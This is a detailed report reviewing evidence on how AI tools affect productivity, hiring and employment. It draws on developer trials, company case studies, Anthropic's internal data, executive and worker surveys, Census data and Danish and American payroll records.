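The mistaken belief may matter for longer than the slowdown. Better models can make the work faster, but a developer does each task only once and so can't compare how long it takes with and without AI. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them have the same problem.

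METR looked at 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. The likelier explanations include the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the size and complexity of the code. An expert who already knows where a bug is needs little help finding it, and may have to tell the AI things that nobody has written down. This fits Patel's argument that models struggle with knowledge specific to one workplace.

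The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's range ran from 2% to 39%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, used a stricter method for small samples and got a range that just includes no effect. It also found that the developers' total hours were 24% higher with AI. This exceeds METR's 19% because METR's figure gives every task equal weight, while total hours depend mostly on the long tasks. If AI leaves a one-hour task unchanged but stretches a ten-hour task to 14 hours, the average slowdown per task is about 18%, but total hours rise from 11 to 15, or 36%. An employer who pays by the hour would care more about the total.

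### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

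The change from slower to faster suggests that the tools improved, but METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

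Keeping tasks out of a trial can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts two of them to two hours each but doesn't help with the rest. AI would save her 16 of 100 hours. If she keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, which makes it more likely that the missing tasks had large savings. The size of any such savings is unknown because those tasks aren't in the data.

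It also became harder to measure how long each task took, because developers often did something else while an agent worked.

METR has considered several new designs, each with drawbacks. If METR set the tasks itself, developers couldn't choose them, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. Having each developer work entirely with or entirely without AI would also prevent them from holding back individual tasks, but even fewer would agree to join. Their reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, but it is weak evidence of how much time AI saves, because the developers in the first trial also thought it was saving them time.

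### A trial in ordinary offices

The largest office trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon and co-authors, several of whom work for Microsoft, describes a six-month experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. A random selection of the workers received Copilot, and about 80% of them used it. In the second half of the trial, these users spent two fewer hours a week on email and did less work outside normal hours.

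The trial found no change in the number or mix of tasks workers did, and no significant drop in meeting time. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but they need their colleagues' cooperation to shorten a meeting. Two hours is about 5% of a working week, enough for a worker to notice.

### What a trial can't measure

A randomised trial can show that a tool caused a change for the people who took part, but it is much less informative about what would happen if a whole firm used the tool for years.

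A trial that lasts a few weeks may end before people have learned to use the tool well, or may measure their work while they are still experimenting with it. The tool is also often out of date by the time researchers publish the results. For example, the models in METR's first trial are far weaker than the ones on sale in late 2026.

Experiments that give AI to only some staff also give the firm little reason to change its deadlines, approvals or job descriptions. A similar trial of electric power in factories would have missed most of the gains, which came from reorganising the factories. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), managers and staff at 58 companies said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces.

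Trials can also overstate gains. Suppose AI helps an analyst write three reports a week instead of two, and ten colleagues each spend half an hour reading the extra one. A trial that measured only the analyst's output would show a 50% increase and leave out the five hours her colleagues spent reading. Records that cover everyone in a firm can reveal this extra work for colleagues, but without random assignment, researchers have to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed.

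### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, it accepted per engineer each month. It did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

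The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Proposed changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then removed the change seen among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer went from 20 changes a month to 30 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated gain from AI would be about 36% (1.5 divided by 1.1 is about 1.36).

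By this method, output rose by about 12% when developers first used AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level at the amount of use recorded in April 2026. The rest of the doubling came at the same time for everybody, so AI may have caused none of it or all of it, for example through better automated review. He and colleagues conclude that AI raised output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure depends on the method, as two alternatives put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% and 18%, and neither clearly ruled out zero. The researchers think these alternatives understate a gain that grows with use.

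The median change grew from 35 lines of code to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the official target. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain also depended on the age of the code. Developers who adopted AI produced 44% more changes in projects started since 2022 and 12% more in older projects, though the latter gain was too small to distinguish from zero. METR's developers also worked on mature projects, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

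The extra work landed on the people who check code before the company accepts it. The number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half:

| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes that people reviewed more than doubled, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month. The company was producing far more code, but each reviewer did no more careful checking than before.

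Code quality didn't visibly decline. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs after AI-written changes than to add features. But these short-term measures would miss code that works today and is hard to modify in two years. The study also has no data on what the extra code was worth to customers.

The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At 44 changes a month, the April figure works out to about $19 per change, roughly ten times as much as before but still very little compared with a developer's pay.

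### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, to find out how much extra code reaches users. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately, and fewer of them would have done so a year before.

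The study covers three generations of tools. Automatic code completion raised the number of commits, or saved batches of edits, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the gain shrank at each stage between writing code and publishing software:

| What the researchers counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with no AI |
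|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Much of the fall happens near the top of the table. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, because AI can write hundreds of lines where a person might have written twenty. The more important loss comes between pull requests and releases, where people have to review the changes, decide which ones belong in the product, and prepare a version for publication. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means extra code is a very poor substitute for people's time at the later stages. Their estimate is even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

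The percentages are averages across developers, so they are larger than the growth in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by 11%. The effect of agents working alongside developers ranged from 217% for the least active quarter of developers to 62% for the most active.

The figures for commits and releases also describe different groups. The researchers could measure the change in releases only for developers who had published something in the weeks before they adopted AI. For Claude Code, this left 2,800 developers, while the commit figure covers 17,346. Someone who used AI to publish her first program wouldn't count, so the 30% may miss some of AI's effect.

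Some of the estimated gain is probably not due to AI, because developers tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. The same method gave estimated increases in commits of 14% and 23% for two tools without AI. These increases are small compared with 180%, but not compared with the 40% for code completion.

The gain shrank again when the software reached the public. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four stores, and a larger share of them had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. People also have limited time for apps, so even good new ones might mostly take users from others.

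These results don't cover software that companies build for their own use. A small program that saves an accounts department an hour a day would never appear in an app store. AI may be most useful for this kind of software, because such programs used to cost too much to build.

### Better models or more practice

The two studies give different explanations for why the gains grew over time. If the gains grew because the models improved, then the models' limited capability had been holding back output. If developers needed practice instead, even a perfect tool would take time to raise output.

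Demirer and colleagues favour better models as the explanation. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of GitHub Copilot, whose model stayed the same throughout the period studied, showed no such rise. The comparison is imperfect because accepting Copilot's code suggestions takes much less practice than directing an agent like Claude Code.

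He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use of AI. AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5, but this was a weak test because almost everyone at the company used AI by then, leaving only 36 non-users after the last release. Productive developers also accumulate use faster, which could make gains rise with use even if nobody learned anything. And gains didn't rise steadily with months since adoption, as they should have if practice alone explained them. The average gain was 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine.

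Better models are therefore the more convincing explanation for the growth in how much code people write. They did much less to speed up reviewing and publishing it.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic has published unusually detailed records of very heavy AI use. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude for about 60% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. Some of this was exploratory research or extra charts that hadn't been worth the time before. If AI makes such work quick enough to be worth doing, output can grow much faster than its value.

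*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that the count adds up the running time of agents in sessions that employees started, including any helper agents, and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. It assumes a 40-hour week for each employee. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, since five agents that spend an hour trying the same repair would count as five hours, so the ratio is better evidence of how much the company delegates than of how much more it gets done.

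Output per person also rose, with engineers making about five times as many commits as in December 2025. To separate AI's effect from other causes, the researchers followed 192 engineers who had started using agents and 74 who hadn't. The adopters added much more code afterwards, but they had chosen when to adopt agents. The researchers also compared agent-written code with code the same person had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found that the company deleted or reversed both kinds equally often. The report cautions that more code doesn't necessarily mean "better code or business impact" (quoted in Token Runner, *The Missing Junior*, 2026).

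The report also finds that salespeople closed more deals and lawyers processed more contracts. These gains are harder to attribute to AI because demand for Claude was soaring, and salespeople close more deals when more customers want to buy, with or without an agent.

Human attention limited what the agents could do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents, instead of the work itself, rose from 10% to 22%. Meetings took up 20% more of the typical employee's time than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

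Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the report's estimates that reading everything their agents write in a week would take employees 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers have to decide what to leave unread. Hochstein also points out that the report never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs little, so the 80% isn't necessarily a waste, but it does suggest that running more agents would add little unless people could safely check less of the agents' work.

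Anthropic has also shifted its hiring towards experienced staff. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. About a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. But the company tripled in size in a year, so it probably employs more junior technical staff than before, perhaps nearly twice as many. A fast-growing company that can attract almost anyone might also prefer experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI.

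Anthropic sells the agents whose benefits it describes, and outsiders can't check its data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article in which outside researchers question Anthropic's motives and the report's framing ahead of an expected stock-market listing. But some of the findings are awkward for the company, such as the fall in the junior share and the pressure on staff to supervise so many agents.

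The authors think Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers, but few resemble it. Its staff build the models and know their weaknesses, and much of their work is code, which is easier to test than most office work. The company has also reorganised so that agents can follow what people are doing. It discourages work in private messages and unrecorded meetings, so much more of what its staff know is in writing. Hospitals and law firms would find this much harder to copy because many of their conversations must stay confidential.

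## What firms and workers say has changed

About nine in ten executives say AI hasn't changed their firm's employment or productivity, yet most employees at organisations that have introduced AI say it makes them more productive. Both groups can be right, because a worker can easily notice that she saves half an hour each week, even though her employer would find it almost impossible to detect that saving in its sales figures.

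### What executives report and expect

In the largest survey of this kind, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026 how AI had affected their firm's headcount and sales per employee over the past three years, and what effects they expected over the next three. In that survey, 69% of firms used AI, and the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

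| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms reporting no effect on employment | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | Over 90% |
| Average effect on employment so far | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% | About 0 |
| Firms reporting no effect on productivity | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Expected productivity gain, next three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. To calculate averages, the researchers counted every large effect as 7.5% and every small one as 2.5%. They estimated that AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over three years. That figure could easily be too low. If every firm that reported no effect had really gained 0.5%, which few executives would notice, the average gain would be about 0.7%.

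Executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. That cut equals about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. This estimate doesn't include jobs at firms that have yet to open, or jobs created because people have more money to spend.

About 60% of executives still expect no effect on productivity. The 12% who expect a gain of more than 5% account for 0.9 of the overall forecast gain of 1.4 percentage points. If their typical gain were 15% instead of the assumed 7.5%, the overall figure would be about 2.3%.

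The researchers checked how well executives had predicted their firms' growth in the past. Firms that forecast faster growth tended to grow faster, but a firm that forecast sales growth 10 percentage points above another's grew only about 5 points faster on average. This is a respectable record, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of the AI forecasts, because executives can look up last year's sales and learn from their mistakes but can't look up how much of the change AI caused.

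Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs have a worse record. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two annual surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey. In the earlier survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in the next, 14% said it had. The respondents may have changed between surveys, but a gap this large suggests that many firms expected cuts too soon.

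Some executives may also be blaming AI for cuts they would make anyway. British hotels and restaurants expect AI to reduce their employment by 1.8%, one of the largest falls in any sector, but expect much smaller productivity gains than most sectors. A restaurant that loses staff without becoming more productive has to serve fewer customers, and AI gives it no obvious reason to plan for that.

### Why employees expect more jobs

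Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 American workers in December 2025. The workers expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2%. That gap of 1.7 percentage points is wider than the four-country average suggests. The workers also expected a smaller productivity gain than the executives did, 0.9% compared with 2.3%.

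Executives decide how many people to hire, so their employment forecasts are partly statements of intent, and I expect them to be more accurate for that reason. In Britain, the cut in employment that executives expected grew from 0.8% in spring 2025 to 1.4% around the turn of the year. The researchers asked some of the British executives who expected cuts how they would make them. About two thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people, which employees would find hard to predict.

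### What firms told the Census Bureau

The US Census Bureau has twice used the BTOS, its fortnightly survey of businesses, to ask how AI affected total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives the answers:

| Effect of AI on the firm's employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased it | 2.8% | 2.3% |
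| Decreased it | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These percentages almost certainly cover only firms that use AI. Only about 5% of all firms used it in the first wave, so otherwise more firms would have reported an effect than used the technology. Between the two waves, the share of AI-using firms reporting that it cut employment fell, but the share of all firms using AI grew to about a fifth. The share of all firms reporting such cuts therefore rose from roughly 0.1% to 0.4%. Both figures are very small, and part of the rise comes from the bureau's broader definition of AI use.

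Tabarrok reports that the results are much the same across firm sizes and when he weights firms by employment. But the question doesn't cover how many jobs were involved, so a firm that cut one job counts the same as one of equal size that cut a hundred.

The survey also asked how AI affected employees' tasks. According to Bonney and colleagues, 66% of firms use AI to augment tasks. Tabarrok reports from the same survey that 44% of adopters said AI supplemented an employee's work, 10% said it did a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it did something nobody had been doing. The 66% and 44% figures probably differ because they are percentages of different groups. If about a third of adopters reported no effect on tasks, 44% of all adopters would be about 66% of the rest.

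Automation is deepening in the few firms that say AI has taken over some tasks, which are about a tenth of adopters, or 2% of all firms. Between the two waves, the share of these firms saying AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%, and the share saying a moderate number rose from 13% to 22%.

Tabarrok reports that 64% of adopters changed nothing about their business to use AI, while 15% trained existing staff and 15% built new workflows. If the largest gains come from reorganising work, as they did with electric motors, these firms are unlikely to gain much yet. This is good evidence that the speed of organisational change determines how quickly AI has an effect, but it isn't conclusive, because AI's limits could also explain why firms haven't reorganised. A manager whose chatbot can write emails but can't be trusted with an invoice has no reason to redesign her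 accounts department around it.

Bonney and colleagues found that employment declines were associated with using AI in more business functions and with investing in operations to support it. After accounting for these two factors, they found no such association for workers' use of AI on individual tasks. AI may not have caused the declines, since a firm that is already shrinking has a strong reason to automate. But the result suggests that the average answer, which mostly reflects light users, is a poor guide to what happens when a firm uses AI extensively.

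### Interviews at companies that use Claude

Anthropic's interviews, published in November 2026, are more recent and concern heavier users. Its researchers held 66 interviews at 58 American companies. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these included start-ups built around AI, century-old firms, manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies.

All the interviewees were Anthropic customers, and the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent American business. A company that tried Claude and gave up on it would not be in the sample. The interviews were anonymous, but the interviewees were still talking to their supplier. The study is therefore useful for learning how AI changes companies that use it, but not for estimating how many it has changed.

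Two thirds of the companies in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two companies described somebody losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reduced hiring was at companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third of the reduction came from not replacing people who resigned. One company used an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules and then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%.

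Nine companies also cut outsourced software development, customer service or legal work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the study. Many of the contractors were abroad, so American layoff figures and surveys of American workers would not include them.

Two thirds of these companies are hiring less because of AI, yet only 2% of AI users told the Census Bureau that it had reduced employment. Selection and timing explain some of the gap, but the questions also differ. Suppose a company with 100 employees planned to hire 20 more, but because of AI hires only 10. Its headcount has still risen to 110, so a manager who answers the bureau's question by looking at the payroll would say that AI hadn't reduced employment. The same manager would tell an interviewer that the company is hiring less.

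The interviewees' explanation is hard to check because nobody can observe the other ten hires. Investors would also rather hear that a firm needs fewer people because of AI than because sales are slow. Neely notes that the finance chief of ServiceNow, a software company, told investors in October that efficiency gains let it hire fewer people.

Most of the benefits went to the companies. Huxiu reports that among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees. Faisal adds that about half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended existing work, while the rest improved products and services or created new ones. Productivity figures may not capture some of these improvements, because a better service at the same price doesn't necessarily raise sales per employee.

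Interviewees saw the most value where the company had reorganised around AI. Some companies broadened jobs so that one person could handle a whole workflow, which removes the waiting and explaining when work passes between people. Others moved staff to steps that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing code or making sales judgements. These accounts come from managers who led the reorganisations and may have overstated the benefits. Still, they are consistent with the Census Bureau's description of many adopters as having changed nothing and gained little.

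Hiring standards are changing more widely than headcounts. In a Gallup survey, two thirds of employers said that AI has changed what they look for in entry-level workers (Marken and Malek Ash, 2026, *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most*). Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise.

### What workers notice in their own jobs

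Workers mostly report that AI makes their existing tasks faster. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI thought it had improved their productivity and efficiency, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation gets work done. *AI at Work, Quantified*, an article about Gallup's surveys, reports that 31% said, in response to a less demanding question, that AI had changed the way they work.

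These percentages leave out everyone whose employer hasn't introduced AI. In Gallup's February survey of 23,717 American employees, 41% said that their organisation had done so. Multiplying the two gives a rough figure for the whole workforce:

| What employees say | At organisations with AI | As a share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| AI has improved my productivity | 65% | 27% |
| AI has changed how I work | 31% | 13% |
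| AI has transformed how work gets done here (strongly agree) | 14% | 6% |

The figures in the last column are a little too low, because some people use AI at work that their employer did not introduce, and because adoption has grown since February. They still come closest to measuring directly whether ordinary workers notice AI. Perhaps a quarter to a third of American employees think it has made them more productive, and about one in eight think it has changed how they work.

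*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that even frequent users describe fairly narrow changes. They spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. The randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot found a similar pattern, with less time on email and no significant change in meetings. The survey and the trial are more believable because they agree.

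The benefits are also unevenly spread. Gallup's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that people who use AI at work were more likely to have good jobs to begin with. Comparing their satisfaction with that of non-users would therefore exaggerate AI's effect.

### Job losses and the fear of them

Few workers say that AI has cost them a job, though estimates of the share vary between polls. In a poll of 1,250 employed Americans, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). In the same poll, 6% said they had got a role that AI had created, and 9% reported a promotion linked to AI. The poll has a serious gap as a measure of job loss because it covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost one to AI and was still looking.

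By contrast, Revell (2026) reports in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* that only 1% of laid-off workers in Gallup data named AI or automation as the main reason. The two results can hardly both be right. If 3% of workers had lost jobs to AI, and those losses were only 1% of layoffs, there would have been three layoffs for every worker in the country.

Both numbers depend on what people believe about their employer's reasons. Many of the laid-off workers said that their employer had restructured or eliminated their role, which may or may not have been because of AI. Workers who have read for a year that AI is taking jobs may also blame it for an ordinary budget cut. The 3% comes from fewer than 40 people, so the two figures show little more than that such losses are uncommon.

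Worry about the future is much more widespread. The share of American workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). People are more pessimistic about jobs in general. When Pew Research Center asked in June 2026 about AI's effect over the next 20 years, 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose from 58% to 63%.

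Neither poll measures what has happened at work so far. People can become more worried by watching the models improve, or by reading forecasts from the companies that sell them, while their own jobs stay the same. Most people can therefore think AI will destroy jobs while only 6% see their workplace transformed.

### How far to trust what people say

People are bad at estimating how much time a tool has saved them. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them slower, and there is no obvious reason why an accountant would judge better. Gallup's 65% therefore shows that most of these employees like what AI does for them, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce.

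Executives have the opposite problem, because a real gain can be too small for them to see. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI makes that time a quarter more productive, each employee saves 27 minutes of a 40-hour week, and output rises by about 1.1%. Sales per employee often change by more than that in a year for reasons unrelated to AI. An executive who reports no effect may be describing her accounts correctly but missing a gain that would matter a great deal if every firm had it.

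Answers of "no effect" therefore can't distinguish a 1% gain in productivity from no gain. They do rule out large changes at most firms by the winter of 2025 to 2026, since an executive would hardly overlook a 10% jump. Both big surveys of firms also closed before most of 2026's growth in spending on AI. Yotzov and colleagues planned another round for May to July 2026, with four more countries. A clear fall in the share of firms reporting no effect would be much stronger evidence than the current share is.

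Executives may also not know how their staff use AI, and staff have reasons not to tell them. Huxiu describes an executive in Anthropic's study who found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. AI has changed these employees' week considerably without changing the firm's output.

Surveys can also miss the extra work that AI creates. Some interviewees complained of "Claude grenades", long AI-written messages that take seconds to send and much longer to read. One employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions that Claude had helped write. If a survey had asked him about AI's effect on productivity, he might honestly have reported a gain, and only the IT team could have reported the extra work the instructions caused.

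## Employment and pay records

Payroll and tax records show who has a job and what it pays, regardless of what workers and executives believe about AI. They don't show why an employer hired one person and not another, so researchers look for AI's effect by comparing groups that it should have affected differently. The two best-known studies compare different groups, and their results seem to conflict. Danes who use chatbots have seen no change in their pay or hours, while in the United States employment has fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

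### Danish workers who use chatbots

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links survey answers from about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours. The survey, conducted in late 2024, covered workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar workers who didn't use chatbots, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT was released. The researchers therefore compared how much each group's pay had changed since the release, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

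By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. An article quoted by FlowingData (2025) reports that the study's earlier version had ruled out effects above 1%, so the update is less precise, but its conclusion is the same. None of the 11 occupations individually showed a significant effect, though those estimates are less precise than the averages.

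A limit of 2% still allows a modest effect. American employees' reported use of AI implies that it raises their output by about 1.1%, and employers could have passed all of that on in pay without the study detecting it. The lack of a detectable rise in earnings is more telling among people who said that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day, over a tenth of their working time.

About 17% of users whose employers promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. Some developers were adapting coding assistants to their own projects, and many teachers were trying to detect homework written by AI. Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks, which helps explain why their hours stayed the same.

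Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes. Too few people switched to affect average earnings. People often change occupation because the new one pays better, so AI may not have caused the faster growth.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that workplaces that encouraged chatbots, about 43% of the total, had no detectable change in total hours or hiring relative to other workplaces. Early-career employment has fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, but not noticeably more at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The largest fall consistent with the estimates is a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of jobs. If every workplace that encouraged chatbots had a fall that large, it would explain only 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a total fall of about 0.6 points.

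The main threat to these results is that AI may also have affected the workers and firms that don't use it. Suppose an accounting firm without AI stops hiring trainees because its manager expects to need fewer of them soon. The study would count the firm as a non-adopter, and the firm's cut in hiring would make the adopters look better by comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that such spillovers seem small, because 99.5% of non-users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings. But everyone in the survey had a job, so the trainees the firm never hired couldn't answer. The records also end before coding agents spread in 2025 and 2026.

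### Young American workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, sorts occupations into fifths by their 2023 exposure scores, and counts the workers of each age. The first version appeared in August 2025, and the latest, from August 2026, has data up to June.

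From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers for every 100 at the start, instead of 110). In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, whereas a general decline in demand for accounting, for example, should have hurt accountants of every age.

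The overall figures barely show the change because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Employment at these firms grew by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread loss of jobs to AI, and they cite several studies with the same finding, including one from 2025 by the Yale Budget Lab.

The shortfall came from hiring, where rates for highly exposed occupations and other occupations diverged after 2022. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, voluntarily or not, and this decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. If firms had been replacing their young staff with AI, more young workers should have been leaving.

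Base pay changed little, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in jobs highly exposed to AI. Other evidence on pay is mixed. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. In Britain, Henseke and colleagues found that the pay advantage of more exposed occupations shrank by about 2%, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release.

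Two further findings suggest that AI plays some part in the American shortfall:

- **Type of use.** The researchers used Claude's logs to measure how far people automate each occupation's tasks. A typical increase in automation went with 9.8 percentage points less employment growth for the youngest workers, and the link weakened steadily with age. Use of Claude as an assistant had no such link with their employment.
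- **Place.** In states where people use Claude most, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%. The fall was smallest in the states that use it least.

Neither is conclusive, because Claude's users are very unlike the workforce as a whole, and the states that use it most may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

### Objections to the payroll result

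Many other things happened to office work between 2020 and 2026. The researchers tested some of them by adding information about each occupation to their estimates. This table compares young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed, using firms with records back to 2018:

| What the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
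| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and allowing for this sensitivity hardly changes the gap. The gap also kept growing after rates had peaked. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected offices.

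There is convincing evidence that the gap does not come entirely from the technology industry, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms makes the gap only slightly smaller.

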